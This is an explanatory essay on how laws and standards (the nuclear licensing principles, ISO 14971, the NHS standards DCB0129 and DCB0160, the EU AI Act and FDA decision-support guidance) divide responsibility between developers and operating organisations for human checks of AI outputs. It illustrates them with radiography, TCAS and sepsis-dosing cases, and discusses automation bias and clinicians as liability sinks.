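A requirement can set a limit without prescribing the method. The sample procedure requires the radiographer to hold any weld with a suspected crack, but its guidance on searching the film is only advisory. She can hold a weld on suspicion alone, but releasing one takes two people. Unnecessary holds cause delays, so the organisation should review holds promptly and track how many were unnecessary.

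How much freedom a procedure can safely give an operator depends partly on whether other people rely on the operator's action. At Überlingen, the Boeing's descent would have been safe if the Tupolev had climbed, as its TCAS advisory instructed. The BFU concluded that TCAS works only if all crews follow their advisories, because a pilot who uses his own judgement can undermine the manoeuvre of a crew he cannot talk to. Its proposed rule still lets pilots disregard an advisory if the manoeuvre would endanger their aircraft. A radiographer who orders an extra exposure does not interfere with anyone else's safety action, so the procedure can leave that choice to her.

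For accidents, ONR suggests short procedures rather than detailed ones, with simple steps based on the symptoms operators can see, since they may not know which fault has occurred. It warns that explanatory text may hinder them. It also expects organisations to revise procedures based on users' experience. A radiographer who departs from line 5 because another search pattern works better should be able to record that reason. The organisation can then test her method and, if radiographers find more cracks with it, change the advice for everyone.

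## Which duties fall on the developer and which on the operating organisation

Under the sample procedure, the radiographer compares the AI's version with the approved one. If they differ, the plant has to ask the developer what has changed. The developer holds the training data, the test results and the error reports from other customers. The operating organisation controls how many films each radiographer reads, who trains the radiographers and what their instructions require.

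A requirement on the operator can go unverified because the developer and the operating organisation each rely on the other. Suppose the developer assumes in its risk assessment that a qualified radiographer verifies every result, and tells customers in the manual to arrange this. The plant then cites that assessment in its safety case as evidence that the AI is acceptably safe. Neither organisation has measured how many of the AI's misses the radiographers find, although the assessment depends on it.

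Laws and standards divide responsibility between the developer and the operating organisation in different ways. A practical way to compare them is to ask which of the two must act if an audit finds that operators approve the AI's results without checking them.

### The nuclear licensee

Under ONR's draft principles, the organisation that holds the nuclear site licence has the prime responsibility for nuclear safety throughout the life of the installation, and cannot delegate it. Designers, manufacturers and contractors also have legal, professional or functional responsibilities. ONR wants the people in the organisation who are directly responsible for safety to own the safety case. The licence holder can pay the developer to write the section on the AI, but its own managers must be able to defend that section. If an AI drafts part of the safety case, ONR expects the owner to oversee that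 part and tell readers where the AI substantially influenced it.

This makes clear who owns the radiographer's check, but it does not give the owner the knowledge to judge that check. If the developer treats its training data as a trade secret, the plant may never learn that the data included few thick welds. British nuclear regulators want licensees to be "intelligent customers", with enough expertise of their own to specify a product and judge what the supplier delivers. A licensee that cannot get the information it needs can refuse the product or give the AI no credit in the safety case. A small hospital buying its first AI has less expertise and probably less bargaining power.

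### Information for safety in medical devices

ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, places its duties on the manufacturer. Under the 2019 edition, manufacturers are to control risks first through inherently safe design and manufacture, then through protective measures such as alarms, and last through "information for safety" (warnings, instructions and contraindications), with training where appropriate. An instruction in the manual for doctors to check an AI's recommended dose is therefore the lowest-priority type of control.

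In Europe there was a long dispute about whether information for users reduces risk at all. The 1993 medical devices directive required manufacturers to inform users of residual risks, the risks that remain after all protective measures. The European edition of the standard, EN ISO 14971:2012, included an annex on where the standard departed from the directive. According to the annex, telling users about a residual risk does not reduce it, so manufacturers could not count information for users as additional risk reduction.

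Suppose an AI recommends a dangerous dose once in 1,000 uses, and the manual tells doctors to compare each dose with the patient's previous one. If doctors who follow the instruction catch half of the dangerous doses, the manufacturer might claim that only one use in 2,000 results in an uncaught dangerous dose. Under the 2012 annex, the manufacturer still had to use the rate of one in 1,000.

Taken literally, the annex led to odd results, because an instruction to sterilise a surgical instrument plainly prevents infections. But the annex also stopped manufacturers from claiming that they had controlled a defect by printing a warning about it. The dispute concerned two uses of information. "The AI may recommend unsafe doses" is a warning that a risk exists, whereas "compare the dose with the previous one" is an instruction for avoiding harm. The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017, which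 replaced the directive, lists information for safety as the last step in controlling risk and separately requires manufacturers to inform users of residual risks. The 2019 edition of ISO 14971 makes the same distinction.

A manufacturer may now count an instruction as reducing risk, but ISO 14971 also requires it to verify that each risk control is effective. For an instruction, this usually means watching representative users in a usability test. If a few dozen doctors follow the instruction in a test before the product goes on sale, that is little evidence that doctors will still follow it after a year of good advice from the AI. By then the hospital controls the conditions of use instead of the manufacturer, and the standard does not bind the hospital.

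### Two standards for English healthcare

England has separate standards for the developers of health IT systems and the organisations that use them. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains that DCB0129 applies to manufacturers, and DCB0160 to the hospitals, general practices and other care organisations that deploy and use the systems. A manufacturer must manage clinical risks, keep safety documents and appoint a clinical safety officer. The care organisation must assess and manage the risks of introducing and using the system in its own setting. NHS England still requires manufacturers that have already followed ISO 14971 to comply with DCB0129.

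If a manufacturer's safety case relies on doctors comparing two doses, the hospital can use its own safety case to show how doctors on its wards will make that comparison. This arrangement best suits a requirement that depends on both organisations, because each has to write down its part.

The standards' legal force is weaker than some official advice suggests. NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* tells developers that the guidance is legally required. But according to the national review, health and care bodies need only "have regard to" the current versions, which date from 2018. Parliament has since changed the underlying law to allow standards that are binding on organisations, from July 2025, and on IT providers, from February 2026. NHS England expects future revisions to use these powers.

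The review also acknowledges that the current standards do not adequately address AI. In 11 focus groups in 2025, manufacturers, care providers and safety officers supported mandatory standards and consistently said that current ways of securing compliance are insufficient. NHS England's *Clinical risk management* (2018), the catalogue entry for DCB0129, still lists the standard as active. The consultation on revising both standards closed on 11 September 2026, so for now hospitals and manufacturers have to use the 2018 versions.

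### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 divides the duties for AI systems it classes as high-risk. It calls the developer the "provider" and the operating organisation the "deployer". Three articles in the 2024 text matter most for a human check.

| Article | Who has the duty | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | Developer | Make the output interpretable, and supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and human oversight measures |
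| 14 | Developer | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, build in oversight measures where feasible, and identify others for the operating organisation to carry out |
| 26 | Operating organisation | Follow the instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, monitor the system, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months |

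Unusually for a law, Article 14 mentions automation bias. The developer must supply the system in a way that enables overseers to remain aware that they may rely on it too much. Awareness is a modest aim, because warnings alone have done little to reduce the bias. The three articles do not require anyone to measure how many of the AI's errors overseers catch, although a developer could hardly show that oversight is effective without some such evidence. Gitau (2026) points out in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* that the Act does not settle how to divide responsibility when a clinician accepts a result without adequate scrutiny.

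None of these duties applies yet, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the AI Omnibus, postponed them in July 2026. National Law Review reports that the date for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those in critical infrastructure, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the date for AI in products already covered by EU safety law was postponed by a year, to 2 August 2028.

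Medical devices belong to the later group, but that may change. The European Commission proposed in December 2025 to exempt them from most of the Act, and the law firm Gleiss Lutz reports that the Council and the European Parliament rejected this in May 2026. In *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, Taylor Wessing expects the question to return in the pending revision of the device rules, in which the Commission has proposed making those rules the primary framework.

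### When a doctor's review decides the software's legal status

In the United States, the opportunity for a human check can decide whether medical device law applies at all. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded some decision-support software from the legal definition of a device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), final guidance that the Food and Drug Administration issued in January, sets out how the agency interprets the exclusion. Software must meet four criteria, the last three of which Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) lists:

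1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images or signals from diagnostic equipment.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a healthcare professional.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that the professional is not meant to rely primarily on the recommendation.

An AI that reads X-rays fails the first criterion, however easily a doctor could check its results. For software that works from patient records, the fourth criterion is often the hardest to meet. A program that recommends an antibiotic may fall outside device law if it shows the test results and the guideline behind the recommendation. If it showed only the name of the drug, the FDA would regulate it as a device.

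According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling state the intended use, the patient population and the required inputs, and describe in plain language how the developer built and validated the algorithm. National Law Review reports that the FDA's 2026 guidance drops most of the wording under which software for time-critical decisions automatically counted as a device. The FDA now considers urgency and the level of automation when it judges whether a professional can review the recommendation independently. The law firm Hooper Lundy adds that the agency will not enforce the device rules on some software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate.

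A reasonable argument for the exclusion is that a doctor can follow a printed guideline without FDA approval of it, and software that applies the same guideline and shows its reasoning adds little risk. But the fourth criterion concerns what the software is intended to make possible, so a developer can meet it with clear documentation that few doctors ever open.

The exclusion rests on the expectation that doctors will review the software's recommendations, but it also removes a source of reports that might show that they do not. Device manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA, while developers of excluded software have no such duty under device law.

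### An AI that recommends sepsis treatment

*Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Jia, Lawton and colleagues, 2021) shows how one team divided the controls in practice. Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's response to infection. Doctors treat it partly with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. The researchers adapted a published model, trained on hospital records, that recommends doses of both. In their workflow, a doctor records a dose before seeing the AI's recommendation, then makes the final decision, and a nurse gives the drugs. They chose this order partly so that later trials could measure how much the AI changes doctors' decisions.

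Two safety engineers, two machine-learning engineers and an intensive care consultant looked for ways each step could go wrong. They identified six hazards for vasopressors: giving none, giving one unnecessarily, giving the wrong drug, giving the wrong dose, changing the dose suddenly, and giving the drug late. They studied sudden dose changes in most detail. A sharp drop can cause organ failure through low blood pressure, and a sharp rise can cause a stroke. The team listed 19 possible causes at four points in the workflow.

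| Where the cause arises | Examples | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Giving the drug | A kinked line or a nurse's calculation error | Existing safeguards, such as the pump's alarm |
| The doctor's final decision | The doctor does not check the current dose, or accepts a sharp change because of automation bias | Clinicians and their training, and information on which patient data matter most to the model |
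| The AI model | Unsuitable inputs or training data | Six requirements on the model |
| Data that enter the model | Another patient's test results | Design of the user interface |

All six formal requirements apply to the model. The main one requires sudden changes in the recommended dose to be close to clinicians' practice. Jia and colleagues tested the model against this requirement on the records of 2,160 patients, counting those whose dose at some point jumped by more than 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute. The doctors made such a jump for 60 patients (3%), and the original model recommended one for 756 (35%). They then gave the model the change from the previous dose as an extra input and penalised large jumps during training. The new version recommended a jump for 170 patients (8%). The researchers judged the requirement met, although 8% is nearly three times the doctors' rate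 and they had set no figure for "close".

The redesign made the doctor's task much easier, but doctors would still have to reject many of the model's recommendations. If they accepted every recommendation from the redesigned model, 170 patients would have a large jump. To bring that down to 60, doctors would have to reject the jump for 110 of them, or about 65%, compared with 92% for the original model. This rough calculation treats the extra jumps as mistakes, though some may have suited the patient.

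A failure to check the current dose is on the list of causes, but the safety case does not require the doctor to compare the recommended dose with the current one. Clinicians and their training appear as a barrier, but the paper describes evidence only for the claims about the model and none for this barrier. Jia and colleagues set out to study the model, so the gap reflects the scope of their work. A hospital using the system would have to fill that gap.

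Some evidence suggests that doctors can correct poor AI advice on sepsis. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 American critical care physicians imperfect AI advice on complex cases. Those who saw simple recommendations chose the best treatment in 56.3% of decisions, whereas always following the advice would have produced the best treatment in 31.8%.

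Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, took a similar approach with a related model, the AI Clinician. They defined four dangerous decisions, such as giving little fluid and no vasopressor to a patient with low blood pressure, and penalised the model for making them in training. The retrained model made 12% fewer such decisions than the doctors in the records, though some of those doctors may have had good reasons for theirs. The researchers again changed only the model and left its use at the bedside for later work.

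### Clinicians as "liability sinks"

The sepsis paper presents it as an advantage that an accountable doctor makes the final decision. Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), three of whom had worked on that paper, warn in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* that under this arrangement doctors may absorb legal liability for an AI's errors as a heat sink absorbs unwanted heat. They argue that having the doctor decide first, as in the sepsis workflow, gives little protection, because a doctor who then disagrees with the AI still has to choose between their own decision and the AI's.

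NHS guidance leaves the final decision to a healthcare professional, who may be legally accountable for it. The professional cannot see how the AI reached its recommendation and may not know its weaknesses. For example, an AI for diabetes might be less accurate for patients from some ethnic backgrounds. If a patient is harmed, the patient's lawyers will look for the easiest claim to prove, which is usually that the professional was negligent. The employer normally pays, under vicarious liability, but only after the professional is found to be at fault.

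A claim against the developer is harder to win. The Consumer Protection Act 1987, which governs product liability in England and Wales, predates modern software. Lawton and colleagues think that software supplied without hardware probably does not count as a product under the Act. The patient would also have to prove a defect in a system that even experts struggle to interpret. A doctor who loses a case can seek a contribution from the developer, but would face much the same difficulties, and the contract may rule out such a claim.

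Lawton and colleagues argue from the structure of the law and describe no case in which a court has held a doctor liable for an AI's error. Fotheringham and Smith (2024), in *Accidental injustice*, similarly conclude that courts would probably find clinicians solely negligent for harm from software defects. But Browne Jacobson's *Damned if they do, damned if they don't* explains that English courts ask whether a responsible body of professionals would have acted in the same way, so doctors are not liable for every bad outcome. If competent doctors generally follow a well-tested AI, following it may be a good defence. The patient might then receive no compensation from anyone.

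That defence could also put pressure on doctors who disagree with the AI. Mondaq's *Doctors, bots and the buck* reports that Medical Protection, an organisation that defends doctors, is concerned that clinicians could face negligence allegations for rejecting good advice as well as for following bad advice.

Another reply is that liability gives doctors a reason to check. In the experiments that Stein cites, people who felt accountable made fewer automation errors, so removing all liability from doctors could weaken the check. But accountability can improve only a check that the doctor is able to do. It would be fairer to make each party answer for what it could have prevented. The developer would answer for a weakness it knew about and did not disclose, the hospital for giving doctors only 20 seconds per decision, and the doctor for ignoring a clear warning when there was time to read it.

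Fotheringham and Smith propose considering a change in the law to pool the risk, so that compensation need not depend on blaming one clinician. A 2024 EU product liability directive expressly covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, but it does not change the law in England.

Lawton and colleagues would also redesign the AI. It could predict the effect of each treatment, for example on the risk of a heart attack, and leave the doctor and patient to choose. They think doctors would more readily accept liability for decisions they understand and control. But giving doctors more control may be fairer to them without being safer for patients. In Sivaraman and colleagues' experiment, physicians who received a less prescriptive type of advice chose the best treatment less often (in 42.9% of decisions) than those who saw simple recommendations.

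### If operators are not checking

Liability matters after someone has been harmed. Suppose a hospital's records show that doctors accept almost every recommended dose within five seconds, but no patient has been harmed yet. The table shows who would have to act under each arrangement. The first row uses a nuclear plant instead of a hospital.

| Arrangement | Who must act | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
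| British nuclear licence | The licensee | It may lack information about the AI |
| ISO 14971 | The developer, once it learns of the problem | The standard does not oblige the hospital to tell it |
| DCB0129 and DCB0160 | The hospital, and the developer if its safety case relies on the check | Means of securing compliance are weak |
| EU AI Act, once its duties apply | The hospital, and the developer if the design makes oversight ineffective | The duty to suspend use may not apply |
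| US law, for software outside the device rules | Nobody under device law, though the hospital and doctors still owe patients a duty of care | Nobody has to look for the problem |

The division of duties is clearest in the nuclear industry, where the licensee must restore the check or stop relying on it and cannot cite the developer's manual as a defence.

Under the EU AI Act, the hospital's duties depend on why the doctors' check failed. If doctors skip a check that the instructions require, the hospital is in breach of Article 26 and has to correct this. The same article requires the hospital to suspend the system and inform the developer and the authorities if it has reason to think that use "in accordance with the instructions" may present a risk. On a literal reading, this applies when doctors follow the instructions and still miss the AI's errors, but not when they ignore the instructions,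 even though ignoring them may be more dangerous. In either case, the hospital must report any incident that causes serious harm.

A contract can close some of these gaps before anyone uses the AI. The hospital could agree to send the developer its override rates and the results of tests with known errors, and the developer could agree to report errors that other customers have found. The contract could also set a minimum rate at which doctors must catch the AI's errors, and name the person who must switch the AI off if the rate falls below that minimum.
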